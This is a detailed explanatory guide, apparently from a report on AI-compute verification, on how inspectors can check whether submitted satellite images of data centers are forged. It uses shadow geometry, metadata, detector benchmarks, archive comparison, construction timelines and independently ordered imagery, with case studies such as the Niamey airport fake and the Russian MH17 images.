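The declination is how far north or south of the equator the sun is that day, from 23.4° north in June to 23.4° south in December. The hour angle is 15° for each hour before or after solar noon. For the place and time in the Antarctic scene record, the formula gives an elevation of 22.4°, and Vantor's figure is 22.5°. An inspector can check the sun angle in a submitted file's metadata the same way.

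In the invented case the latitude is 40° north, and 10:30 solar time makes the hour angle 22.5°. On 14 March the sun is about 2.5° south of the equator, which puts it between 42° and 43° above the horizon. The hall is 15 m high, so its shadow should be between 16 and 17 m long, or about 55 pixels. Other dates give different results:

| Date, at 10:30 solar time | Sun's elevation | Shadow of the 15 m hall | Direction of the shadow |
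|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 42–43° | 16–17 m | 31° west of north |
| 21 June | 65° | 7 m | 56° west of north |
| 29 September | 42–43° | 16–17 m | 31° west of north |
| 21 December | 23° | 35 m | 22° west of north |

An image from midsummer would stand out, but one from late September would not, because the sun follows the same path then as in mid-March. If the insider passed off an autumn image as a spring one, inspectors would have to look at the crops and trees instead.

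The precision of the date estimate also varies over the year. In March, an error of 1 m in measuring the shadow shifts the estimated date by about five days. Around midsummer the sun's path hardly changes, so from 1 June to 11 July the hall's shadow would stay within about a pixel of its length on 21 June.

For the length test, inspectors need to know the hall's height, and with only one image they may have no source for it except the insider or the shadow itself. If they work out the height from the shadow, they can't then use that shadow to check the date. They can avoid this problem by using the shadow of an object of standard size, such as a shipping container. The direction test does not depend on height, and it also distinguishes morning from afternoon. At 13:30, when WorldView-1 passes over, the shadow would be as long as at 10:30 but would fall east of north.

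Sloping ground changes the shadow's length. If the ground slopes down at 5° in the direction of the shadow, the shadow lengthens to about 18 m, and if it slopes up at 5°, the shadow shortens to about 15 m. Builders usually level the site of a large hall, so slope matters more for the shadows of the trees and pylons around it.

The viewing angle can cause a larger error. When a satellite takes an image at an angle, buildings appear to lean away from it, and the roof shifts in the image by the building's height times the tangent of the angle from the vertical. At 30°, the roof of the hall shifts by nearly 9 m. If the satellite is on the same side as the sun, the hall covers part of its own shadow in the image and leaves only 7 or 8 m visible. An inspector who measured that strip from the edge of the roof would mistake a genuine March image for a midsummer one. The correct measurement starts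 at the foot of the wall, and if the building hides it, the inspector has to calculate its position from the viewing angle.

An inspector can compare shadows with one another without knowing the image's date. The sun's rays are nearly parallel across a site a few hundred meters wide, so every upright object on level ground should cast its shadow in the same direction. If a forger cut the hall from a June image and pasted it into a March one, its shadow would be about 25° out of line with those of the nearby trees. The lean of the buildings should also be consistent, and a forger is more likely to forget this. A careful forger can get both right, most easily by rendering the hall from a three-dimensional model with the sun and camera in the correct positions.

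### Missing and copied metadata

Metadata is the information stored in an image file or delivered with it, such as the time, the coordinates and the satellite's name. Missing metadata is weak evidence of forgery. An employee who saw the image on a colleague's screen may have been able to take only a screenshot or a phone picture. According to SkyFi's *How do I understand the metadata (meta.json) file?*, a buyer gets the capture time, the viewing angle and the sun's elevation in a separate file. That file is easily lost when people pass the image on. A cautious insider may also have removed the metadata because details of an order or a device could help an employer identify them.

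The weight of such evidence depends on how much more often it accompanies fakes than genuine images. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of all submissions are fake, and that 90% of forgers and 80% of genuine insiders send files without metadata. Then 5.6% of the files without metadata would be fake, barely more than the 5% among all submissions. The difference would also be small for other percentages, as long as forgers and insiders omit metadata at similar rates.

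Correct metadata proves little, because a forger can copy it from a genuine scene. For *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, altered 30 genuine satellite images to help other researchers study forgeries. They wrote the map coordinates into the files and supplied the original scenes' acquisition metadata with them. Metadata copied like this would pass every check against the catalog, the orbit and the sensor, because all of it is true of the original scene. To find the forgery, inspectors would have to examine the pixels or get the provider's own copy of the scene.

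Metadata is most useful when a forger has invented it and made a mistake, such as a sun angle that doesn't match the stated time. An inspectorate can safely ask for the original file through a secure channel, as long as it doesn't treat a refusal as proof that the image is fabricated.

### Automatic detectors

A detector is a program trained on many examples to tell real images from fake ones. Some detectors look for faint traces that image generators leave in fine texture and noise. Others train a small classifier on top of a general vision model, using that model's existing representation of what a picture contains, and some combine both methods. Inspectors can already get a detector designed for satellite images. ESA's *Verisat.AI* describes a tool that returns a confidence score and an overlay of suspicious areas, and reports that its prototype was over 95% accurate in a 2025 feasibility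 study.

Accuracy figures like this depend heavily on which images the developers used for the test. In *Deepfake Geography: Detecting AI-Generated Satellite Images*, Mansur Yerzhanuly reports 95.11% accuracy on images he had held back from training. But those images came from the same two collections as his training images, and the fakes in both were made by older adversarial networks. Arndt and colleagues trained five other detectors on each of these collections separately and tested them on images from elsewhere. The detectors averaged 60% accuracy when trained on one collection and 64% when trained on the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

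Arndt and colleagues built GDD, a benchmark of 18,410 images that measures this problem directly. For the main experiment, they trained the five detectors on real images from three sources and fakes from five generators, then ran three tests. The first used new images from the same sources and generators. The second replaced the fakes with ones from three generators not used in training. The third and hardest test also replaced the real images with ones from three new sources.

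| Detector | Familiar sources and generators | New generators | New generators and new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

The last column is closest to an inspectorate's situation, because an inspectorate can't know which generator a forger used or which satellite an insider's image came from. The most accurate detector in that column, DINOv3-sup, correctly classified 93% of the real images and 72% of the fakes.

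Those averages combine very different results for different generators. DINOv3-sup caught 324 of the 333 fakes made with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general-purpose model, but only 101 of the 333 made with RSPaint, which researchers built to paint new objects into overhead images. A forger adding a data center to a real image of farmland would want a tool of that kind. Co-SPY caught the most RSPaint fakes, 192, but it also labeled 272 of 333 real images from one of the new sources as fake, so a fake verdict from it is weak evidence.

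Detectors tended to reject genuine images that were cloudy, low in contrast or black and white, or that showed featureless land. All genuine WorldView-1 images are black and white, and a country hiding a data center might well build it on featureless land. Increasing the contrast before the test reduced the false alarms of two detectors but slightly increased those of DINOv3-sup.

More training images alone don't solve this. GDD has about 2% as many images as the largest earlier collection, yet detectors trained on it did better on unfamiliar images, which Arndt and colleagues attribute to its greater variety. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) find the same weakness in detectors for AI-generated images in general. They improve detection by searching a generator for images that the detector gets wrong and training on those, but the problem recurs with each new generator.

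The file may also have lost the traces a detector needs. Geoawesome, a website about mapping technology, points out that cropping, recompression and screenshots can remove them. A frightened employee is likely to send a screenshot, and a forger can take one deliberately to remove the traces.

#### Finding the altered part

Another kind of program, a localization model, marks the pixels it classifies as altered. This could be more useful to inspectors than a single result for the whole image, since they could look closely at a marked building and ignore a marked patch of forest. Researchers score these models with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the proportion of marked pixels that were altered with the proportion of altered pixels that the model marked.

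Arndt and colleagues trained TruFor, a localization model, on FLDCF, an earlier collection of altered satellite images. It had a nearly perfect score of 0.951 on other FLDCF images, but scored 0.266 on GDD. The version that TruFor's developers had released, trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.620 on GDD, so training on the earlier satellite collection had made the model worse at the new task. Arndt and colleagues note that FLDCF's forgeries fill random areas with approximations of what was there before, while a real forger adds or removes something specific.

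Training on GDD raised the score to 0.795, but the model still had trouble with objects copied from elsewhere in the same image and with files in which the forger had kept the generator's whole output. All the inpainted examples came from one generator, RSPaint, and GDD does not yet test localization on forgeries from unfamiliar tools, so the score will probably be lower on the files inspectors receive.

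#### How many flagged images are fake

If fakes are rare, most of the images flagged by even a fairly accurate detector will be genuine. On the hardest test, DINOv3-sup flagged 72% of the fakes and 7% of the genuine images. If an inspectorate received 1,000 images and 5% were fake, a detector with those rates would flag 36 of the 50 fakes and about 67 of the 950 genuine images. Only 35% of the roughly 103 flagged images would be fake, so rejecting them all would mean throwing away nearly two genuine images for each fake.

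No one knows what share of submissions to an AI inspectorate would be fake, and the result depends strongly on it:

| Fakes among all submissions | Fakes among flagged images | Fakes among images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 72% | 7% |
| 50% | 91% | 23% |

A flag still raises the chance that an image is fake from 5% to 35% in the first row. That justifies examining the image sooner or more closely, but not rejecting it. In the last row, where a hostile state has flooded the inspectorate with fakes, almost every flag is correct, but nearly a quarter of the unflagged images are also fake.

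The calculation also assumes that forgers do not adapt. If all 50 fakes in the first example came from RSPaint, the detector would flag only about 15 of them, and the share of fakes among flagged images would fall to about 19%. A forger with access to a detector can also keep generating images until one passes, and Verisat's developers put a demonstration version online for anyone to try.

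## Comparing the submitted image with archived images of the same place

An inspector can compare the submitted image with pictures that satellites took of the same place over the previous two years. A forger who keeps adjusting an image until it passes a detector still cannot change those archived pictures. Providers stored them before anyone made the allegation, and usually had no reason to care about the site. The pictures may show the whole construction of a large building, including the strip of land cleared for a new power line. With the coordinates, an inspector can go through much of this record in an afternoon, for free.

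### The archives

Five kinds of archive are useful, and they differ most in how often they photograph a place.

| Archive | Pixel size | Frequency | Start | Cost | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Every 5 days | 2015 | Free | European Union and ESA |
| Landsat | 30 m | Every 8 days | 1972 (30 m since 1982) | Free | US government |
| Planet's near-daily images | 3–4 m | Almost every day | About 2017 | Subscription | US company |
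| High-resolution catalogs | 0.3–1 m | Irregular | About 2000 | About $15 to several hundred dollars per km² | Mainly US and European companies |
| Aerial surveys | 0.05–0.3 m | Every year or every few years | Varies | Varies | Companies and national mapping agencies |

Sentinel-2 is the obvious archive to start with. According to ESA, the first satellite launched in June 2015 and the second in March 2017, so the five-day interval between images holds only from 2017 on. Images are temporarily more frequent because a third satellite joined in September 2024, and ESA's *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign* announced that the oldest one would keep working until 31 December 2026. According to EU Space, the oldest satellite adds an image every 10 days over Europe and every 20 days elsewhere.

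The hall in the invented case would fill only about 28 Landsat pixels. But Landsat's record goes back much further than Sentinel-2's, and a different government controls it. Anyone who wanted to erase a building from both would need help in Washington as well as in Europe. Planet's images are the best way to fill gaps left by clouds, and the hall would cover about 2,800 of their 3 m pixels.

Only the high-resolution catalogs and the aerial surveys show individual cooling machines. Epoch AI buys existing images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus through the marketplace SkyWatch, and uses aerial images from Vexcel. Aerial images are the sharpest, but a survey company needs permission to fly, and a country with a secret data center is unlikely to give it.

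### Finding the place and lining up the images

Inspectors may be able to find a building even if an insider knows only roughly where it is. When Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county in Google Earth, saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A building's absence from Epoch AI's database is little evidence that it doesn't exist, because Epoch AI estimates that the database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026.

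Once inspectors have a location, they compare the submitted image with archived images to check that it shows the same place. They match features that last for years, such as road junctions, streams, railway lines, field boundaries and older buildings, rather than crops, vehicles or soil color, which change. A match rules out a genuine image of somewhere else, but someone could still have added a data hall to a genuine image of the right place.

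Next, the inspector aligns the images, usually by marking the same dozen or so points in both and having software shift, rotate and stretch one image until the points coincide. The points should be on the ground, because a tilted view can shift the hall's roof in the image by almost a whole Sentinel-2 pixel. The inspector can then switch back and forth between the images, as fact-checkers did with the faked pictures of the base in Bahrain.

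### The nearest dates on either side

The inspector then looks for the last clear archive image before the claimed date and the first one after it. In the invented case, the claimed date is 14 March. If the hall appears in both images, it was almost certainly there on 14 March. If it appears in neither, the submitted image is false or misdated.

Investigators used this method to examine a January 2026 drone strike in Niger. Human Rights Watch's *Niger military drone strike kills 17 civilians* (2026) compares low-resolution images of the village of Kokoloko from two consecutive days. Burn marks are visible on 7 January but not on the morning of 6 January, and a NASA fire-detection system detected active fires at 1:31 p.m. on the 6th. The frequent low-resolution images established the date of the burning, but the sharp image that showed which parts of the village had burned was taken two weeks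 later, on 20 January.

An inspectorate could likewise count the chillers in a sharp archive image from May and use the coarse images from March to May to check whether the site had expanded during that time.

The weather affects how close in time the nearest clear images are to the claimed date. If the sky over the site is clear on 40% of passes, and passes are independent, there is about a 61% chance of getting a clear Sentinel-2 image within 15 days before the claimed date and another within 15 days after it. Within 30 days on each side, the chance is about 91%. In practice, cloudy weather comes in spells, so the odds are worse in a gray winter.

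### Following the construction

Images from before the claimed date are harder for a forger to deal with, because they have to show the building going up in the right order. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight steps, from clearing the site to commissioning, when the operator tests everything and switches the data center on.

Even the earliest construction work can be visible at 10 m per pixel. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before Khazna announced it had broken ground at Ajman showed the outline of the site and a dark line across disturbed soil. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

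Commissioning is the hardest step to see, but turning cooling fans are sometimes a clue. A satellite can record the different colors of an image at slightly different moments, so anything that moves in between gets colored fringes. In Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, analysts judged that one building at Huawei's site in Horinger, China, was operating in August 2026 partly because they saw such fringes on its cooling-tower fans. A sharp optical image can therefore sometimes show inspectors that fans are turning, but not how much power the chips are using.

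#### How long it takes

To decide whether a sequence is plausible, inspectors need to know how fast people build data centers. The published figures measure different things:

- Lovely's trade-press article gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of a data center in most US markets (Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*). Connecting it to the grid can take much longer, with an average wait of four years.
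- Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates one to two years for a data center costing about $3 billion, which is roughly what 100 MW costs.
- For the giant American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1,000 MW ranges from 1 to 3.6 years.

Builders have also become faster. The monitoring company SynMax used weekly satellite checks to follow 138 American projects due to open in 2025. Its *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that the median project took five months less than the time assumed in older planning models, and that large sites were built about as fast as small ones. SynMax sells forecasts, and its figures leave out projects that never broke ground.

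Inspectors should be careful about concluding that a building went up too fast to be real. In the most extreme example, Meta cleared land for one site by 27 April 2025 and had the first structures up by 22 June, eight weeks later, because it put its chips in large fabric tents while the permanent buildings were unfinished. Delays are also normal. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in January 2025, so a plot that looks the same for months is not suspicious in itself.

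Nearly all these figures come from the United States. A government that builds in secret could skip permits and the queue for grid power, but it might have trouble buying transformers.

### The invented case

If 40% of the roughly 110 Sentinel-2 passes in the 18 months before 14 March were clear, the archive would hold about 44 usable images, or one every 12 days on average. This estimate may be slightly high, because eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2* gives the mission's aim as a cloud-free product every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa, which would mean 18 to 36 images. But an inspector needs clear sky over only a few hundred meters, so they can use many images that are cloudy elsewhere.

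Ajman makes a good comparison because its planned capacity is also 100 MW. Archived images and company announcements date its stages well enough to compare them with the insider's story, in which work began in September of the year before last.

| Months after start | Ajman | Same point in the insider's story | What Sentinel-2 should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disturbed soil, start of a road | September | Bare ground where crops grew |
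| 6 | Foundations partly laid | March | Pale concrete on part of the plot |
| 10 | Steel frame nearly complete | July | The hall's outline, with an uneven surface |
| 13 | Roof well advanced | October | An even block of about 250 pixels |
| 18 | Unfinished, on the company's schedule | March | The hall, and a substation of about 150 pixels |

The insider's site would have to go through the last stage of construction faster than Ajman, since Khazna's later schedule put completion of the first phase at 26 months. This is not a serious problem for the story, because Ajman covers 100,000 m², four times the area of the alleged hall. In its data on building speeds, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation, unless the cooling or power equipment is late. For the hall to be running on 14 March, the roof would have to be finished by about 15 October, which fits the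 table.

If the hall is real and the dates are right, a clear archived image from late October should show a roof, and one from the previous autumn should show bare soil. If the forger painted the hall onto farmland, about 44 archived images will show a field being plowed, planted and harvested. If the hall is real but the forger invented its history, the roof may already be there in the first archived image.

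The inspector can also use images taken after March. The allegation arrived in October, and seven months of satellite passes at the same rate of clear sky would add about 17 images. A building that size should appear in all of them unless somebody demolished it. Clouds can make the dates uncertain, but they are unlikely to hide the hall for the whole period.

Sentinel-2 images cannot show how many chillers there are, because each chiller covers less than a third of a pixel. A long row might lighten or darken a strip beside the hall, but the strip would look much the same with 60 machines as with 80. The insider's figure of 100 MW depends on that count, so the inspector also has to search the catalogs of high-resolution images. If the inspector is lucky, somebody ordered an image of a nearby town that includes the hall at its edge. For a remote site, there may be no sharp images taken since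 the work began.

### The wrong airport in Niamey

On the night of 28 January 2026, gunmen attacked the international airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, and the air base beside it. News reports soon carried an overhead image of an airport with smoke and fires. Stephen Wood of Vantor told Werner that his company's analysts compared ground features in that image with those in a photograph of the Niamey airport taken by Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite on 29 January. They found that the image in the news reports showed a different airport and that the smoke and fires were AI-generated.

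The analysts did not need an archived image from the same date to see that the airport was wrong. Runways and terminals stay where they are, so an image from the year before would have been enough. A same-day image is more useful for checking the smoke, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fire can burn out between two satellite passes. An inspector in a similar position should compare the fixed structures first.

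Wood's account comes from a company that sells satellite images and benefits when people trust them, but others can check the comparison. Getty Images' *Niamey Airport And Military Bases After Attack* (2026) offers one of Vantor's pictures from that day for licensing, and Channels TV's *What We Know About Niger Airport Attack* (2026) shows a picture from 29 January by Planet, a competitor, in which damage is visible on hangar roofs.

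As with the base in Bahrain, the fake picture was of a real attack. Crisis Group's *Islamic State Assault on Niger Airport Tests Military Rulers* cites satellite images of at least three damaged hangars.

### The Russian images of flight MH17

A much more thorough comparison concerns satellite images that the Russian Defense Ministry published. On 17 July 2014, a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later the ministry released six images. One, dated 14 July, showed a Buk missile launcher at a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk. Another, dated 17 July, showed the same yard without it, as if Ukrainian troops had taken the launcher out to fire at the airliner.

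The first analysis, Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015), used two methods. One was error level analysis, a search for parts of a JPEG file that respond differently to compression, since a pasted object may have been compressed differently from its surroundings. From this, Bellingcat judged it highly probable that someone had added clouds to the 17 July picture of the base. It also noted that the file had been processed in Photoshop.

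Specialists in image forensics disputed the use of error level analysis. Sharp edges, smooth areas and repeated saving all change the result, even in an unforged image. The ministry's files were poorly suited to this test because someone had labeled them, shrunk them to 900 by 600 pixels and compressed them again. Photoshop is also commonly used to add labels.

Bellingcat's other method was to compare the pictures with dated images in Google Earth, which required no theory about compression. A pool of fluid beneath a leaking vehicle in the yard had grown between 30 May and 19 June. In the ministry's two pictures, the pool was larger than on 30 May and smaller than on 19 June, so they must have been taken between those dates, about a month before the crash. Patterns in the vegetation pointed to the same period.

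Bellingcat then used readers' donations to buy 25 km² of better archive imagery from the American company DigitalGlobe, now part of Vantor. Kyiv Post's *Bellingcat* reports that the group also used this imagery to check whether a truck linked to the missile was missing from its yard, a question nobody could have had in mind when the satellite took the picture.

The image dated from 11:08 local time on 17 July. The ministry had not given a time zone for its own picture, but the two would be no more than 36 minutes apart in either zone. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) lists five differences:

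- The launcher and nearby vehicles were still in the yard.
- Other vehicles stood in different places.
- Vegetation visible in the ministry's picture was gone.
- Worn patches in the grass did not match.
- A field had plow marks that the ministry's picture of the neighboring area lacked.

On most of these points, Google Earth images from 2 and 21 July matched DigitalGlobe's, while images from late May matched the ministry's. Vegetation does not grow back over a cleared patch and vanish again within an hour, although the launcher's absence for a few minutes could have had an innocent explanation. Bellingcat also ruled out an honest mistake with the dates, because the ministry had answered earlier criticism by calling its images "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time".

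The dispute over whether the images had been altered continued for another year. StopFake reports that in 2016 the James Martin Center, an American institute that studies weapons proliferation, examined them with a professional program called Tungstene. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, summarized the result as heavy editing, including added clouds and missile launchers. The result supports the earlier claim of tampering, but readers without the software had to trust the specialists.

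Anyone can repeat the archive comparison. Kyiv Post's *Bellingcat group publishes satellite images confirming presence of Buk in eastern Ukraine* reports that Google Earth later added the same DigitalGlobe image to its public history. This is a large advantage for an inspectorate that must convince governments, some of them hostile, because a diplomat can look at two pictures of a plowed field and see that they differ.

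The case also suggests that inspectors can check a doubtful image date by looking for changes that rarely reverse, such as spreading stains, ripening crops and newly poured concrete. Vehicles are less useful because they come and go. In the invented case, inspectors could use the construction and the surrounding fields.

### When archives mislead

Clouds are the most common problem, and they are worst where the wet season lasts for months. Snow can hide foundations just as well. Radar images and Planet's images can fill some of the gaps.

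Online maps cause subtler mistakes. A map service joins many clear images and blends the edges, so two halves of a single site can come from different years, and the date at the bottom of the screen may apply to only one half. Some free mosaics combine images from dozens of dates pixel by pixel, and a hall that stood for less than half of the period they cover may not appear at all. An inspector who relied on such a map could reject a true allegation. Inspectors can avoid this by using single images from a provider's catalog, each with its own scene record. Google's short-lived image generator is another reason for inspectors to refuse Google Earth screenshots as archive evidence.

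The construction test is also of little use when the building is old. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt, and its power is due to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. An increase that large needs new equipment outside, but a smaller conversion might add only a few chillers behind an existing hall, which Sentinel-2 images would not show. BOND notes that xAI fitted out the first Colossus in 122 days inside a former factory, so a decades-old roof does not disprove an insider's story either.

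Finally, archives change over time. Google Earth's late addition of the MH17 image was harmless and useful, but such additions mean that two inspectors who search the same map a year apart may find different images. Providers also reprocess old images to correct their geometry or brightness, which slightly alters nearly every pixel even though no one has tampered with the scene. Deliberate changes, like the invented fields in the image of Volkel Air Base, are rarer and more serious.

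An inspectorate can protect itself fairly cheaply by downloading every available image of the site on the day an allegation arrives and computing a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The 110 Sentinel-2 images in the invented case would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Several large cloud companies keep their own copies of Sentinel-2 and Landsat images, so inspectors can compare files from different hosts and look for the building in both governments' archives. Speed matters most with the commercial catalogs, because a provider can close its archive to customers at short notice, leaving inspectors with only the images they have already saved.

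## Ordering a new image from an independent provider

If the archives have no sharp image of the finished site, inspectors can task a satellite to take one. Prices start at about $750 for a new image with 0.3 m pixels. Because the image doesn't exist before it is ordered, a forger can't have altered it in advance.

### What makes an image independent

An image is independent if the inspectorate chooses the provider, the place and the time, pays for the image, and receives it directly. A forger could exploit any of these steps that someone else controls. Someone who chooses the provider can steer inspectors to a company where a friend works, or to an impostor like the one that used MizarVision's name. Someone who knows the time can prepare the site, for instance by setting out rows of empty metal boxes that look like chillers. Whoever pays can cancel or change the order, and anyone who passes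 the file on can edit it.

Inspectors can't choose the location fully independently, since they have to photograph the site the insider named. This does little harm, because the insider doesn't control what the satellite records there.

An insider may offer to get a second image, perhaps through a contact at a mapping company. Even if the offer is sincere, that image would come through the same person as the first, so inspectors still need to order their own, and they shouldn't tell the insider when they do. An image from a member government's spy satellite has a similar weakness, because that government chose what to photograph and what to hand over, and it may want the allegation confirmed.

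### Placing the order

Customers can place most orders on a web page. Vantor's ordering page, which still carries the name Maxar, lets them set the area, collection window, resolution and acceptable cloud cover.

The area largely determines the price, because providers charge by the square kilometer and set a minimum. LandInfo (2026), an American reseller, published these prices for new images in January:

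| Satellites | Country | Pixel size | Price per km² | Minimum area | Smallest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantor (WorldView-3, Legion) | United States | 0.3 m | $32.50 | 25 km² | $813 |
| Airbus (Pléiades Neo) | France | 0.3 m | $32.50 | 100 km² | $3,250 |
| KOMPSAT-3A | South Korea | 0.4 m | $18 | 100 km² | $1,800 |

LandInfo's prices are for customers in North America, so an inspectorate elsewhere might pay a different amount. Vantor's sharpest images also cost 80% more in some regions where demand is high. The marketplace SkyFi is slightly cheaper. Its *Pricing* (2025) lists new 0.3 m images at $30 per km² with a 25 km² minimum, so the smallest order costs $750. Asking for a smaller area often saves nothing. UP42, another marketplace, bills at least 50 km² for an image from China's Beijing-3A and 100 km² for one from Israel's EROS-C, according to its *Minimum charges for tasking*.

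The hall in the invented case covers only a thousandth of a 25 km² image, but inspectors can use the rest. Analysts did this at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. They traditionally examined the whole of each image and often found related activity near the site, according to *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* (Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). Around a data center, inspectors might find a new power line or housing for construction workers.

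Inspectors should pay for 0.3 m pixels. Vantor's 0.5 m images cost $25 per km², only about $190 less on the smallest order. At 0.5 m, a chiller would be 24 pixels long and about 5 wide, so inspectors could still count the chillers, but the fans on each one would blur together. LandInfo also sells an "HD" version with 0.15 m pixels, which software generates from a 0.3 m image. Inspectors should avoid it, because an accused government could fairly ask which details the satellite recorded and which the software added. For the price of the standard color image, inspectors can instead buy the sharp black-and-white image and the coarser color one as separate files and merge them in-house.

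The further the satellite looks from straight down, the more ground the hall hides. LandInfo's default for Vantor allows an angle of up to 20°, at which a 15 m hall hides a strip about 5.5 m wide on its far side, enough to conceal a row of chillers against the wall. A limit of 15° narrows the strip to 4 m and adds only $50 to the smallest order, but it also gives the satellite about a quarter fewer opportunities to take the image. Inspectors who can afford more could order a stereo pair, two images of the same place from different angles, which SkyFi sells from $1,500. Ground hidden in one image is often visible in the other, and inspectors can use the pair to measure the hall's height without relying on the insider or a shadow.

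The last main choice is the time window. Geopera's *Tasking tiers*, a reseller's guide, says regular orders typically have a window of 7 to 30 days, and priority orders are scheduled ahead of them. SkyFi's surcharge for priority is $55 per km², which raises the smallest order from $750 to $2,125. That is rarely worth paying to check on a building, because the owners can't dismantle a hall and a substation within days. They might move the chips out that fast, but no satellite could see the chips anyway. A longer window also improves the odds of clear weather.

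### The risk of cloud

Suppose the satellite has a 40% chance of a clear view on each attempt. If attempts are independent, all *n* attempts fail with probability 0.6ⁿ, so the chance of at least one clear image is 1 − 0.6ⁿ.

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clear image | 40% | 64% | 78% | 92% | 98% |

A satellite that can photograph the site once every six days would make five attempts in 30 days. In a cloudier place where each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds would be only 67%, and inspectors would need 14 attempts to raise it above 95%.

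These figures are too optimistic because cloudy days come in runs. Suppose that one month in five is overcast throughout, and that half of all attempts succeed in the other months. Attempts still succeed 40% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one of five attempts in the same month succeeds is only about 78%. Even unlimited attempts in one month would not raise this chance above 80%. If an order fails, inspectors should therefore extend it into the next month, which costs less than paying for priority in the same month.

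The cloud limit in the order determines which images the customer has to accept. LandInfo's default for Vantor is 15% cloud or less, and a limit of 5% costs another $20 per km², or $500 on the smallest order. The percentage applies to the whole area, so an image could meet either limit and still have a small cloud over the hall. If clouds are scattered at random, the chance that the hall is hidden is at most 15% under the default limit and 5% under the stricter one. LandInfo's terms for Airbus also mention choosing a cloud-free target, but inspectors would then have to tell the provider exactly which spot interests them.

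### Choosing the providers

An inspectorate shouldn't accuse a government on the basis of one company's image. Adding an image from a second company in the same country strengthens the evidence only slightly. For example, as CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains, every American operator needs a government license that lets the government order it to withhold images.

Inspectors who buy from two sellers may still get both images from the same satellite operator. For example, LandInfo and the marketplace SkyWatch both sell images from Vantor, which runs the WorldView, GeoEye and Legion satellites. Inspectors should therefore check which satellite will take each image and who operates it.

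A reasonable rule is to order images from three operators in three countries. The smallest American, French and South Korean orders in the table cost $5,863 together. But if the suspected data center were in China, the Chinese government could dismiss all three images as the work of the United States and its allies. EOSDA's *High Resolution Imagery Price List* includes other sources, such as Turkey's Göktürk-1, with 0.5 m pixels, and China's own SuperView Neo-1, with 0.3 m pixels. The government would find it very hard to deny a Chinese company's image of an undeclared Chinese data center. But ordering from a Chinese company might alert the people under suspicion, so inspectors should do it only after confronting the government with the other images.

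### Keeping the suspicion secret

Every order reveals to the provider that somebody is interested in a place. If the site's owner learns of the order from the provider, the owner can calculate when the satellite will pass and prepare for it. The owner may also start looking for the insider, and an electrician who recently left would be an obvious suspect.

The simplest precaution is to order a larger area and keep the hall away from the center. A 100 km² image from Vantor costs $3,250, about $2,440 more than the smallest order. SkyWatch accepts orders as small as 1 km², but in open farmland an order that small would reveal that the hall is the target.

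Standing orders better conceal which site inspectors suspect. The inspectorate could order images of ten sites every month, with or without an allegation, for about $8,100 a month from Vantor. A suspected site would join the list at the next monthly change, along with several new sites chosen at random, so inspectors might have to wait up to a month to add it. This precaution fails if the list changes only after an allegation, because the provider would soon notice the pattern. Ordering ten images a month from each of the three operators would cost about $59,000 a month, compared with roughly $3 billion for a 100 MW data center.

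Inspectors can also order through an intermediary, which may keep the satellite operator from learning who the customer is, although some operators may still ask for the final customer's name to comply with sanctions. SkyFi's platform offers images from more than 50 providers, according to CPM Defence Network's *SkyFi* (2026). Using an intermediary adds little or nothing to the price, but the intermediary learns what the inspectorate is looking at and may not be neutral. SkyFi, for example, is also developing a platform for American intelligence and software for US special forces. An inspectorate could divide its orders among several intermediaries so that none sees them all.

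### From the provider to the inspectorate

The inspectorate should download the file from the satellite operator's own server, so that no intermediary can forward or convert it. This could be simple with Airbus, because its *One Tasking* service offers accounts for single orders. Inspectors should ask for the original product with all its metadata, so that they can run the same checks on it as on the submitted image.

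When the file arrives, one inspector computes its hash and a second repeats the calculation. They record the result and the time, lock the original away, and work only on copies. If somebody later accuses them of doctoring the image, they can recompute the hash and show that it hasn't changed.

A government that distrusts the inspectorate will also distrust its records. The inspectorate could therefore send each image file's hash to all parties to the agreement on the day the file arrives. Nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash, so sharing the hash would not reveal the site. If the inspectorate also sent hashes for every routine image, the timing would not reveal anything either.

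A hash computed on receipt can't show whether the file was changed earlier, so inspectors can ask the operator for its own hash through a separate channel, such as a phone number they already had. If the two hashes match, nobody changed the file on the way.

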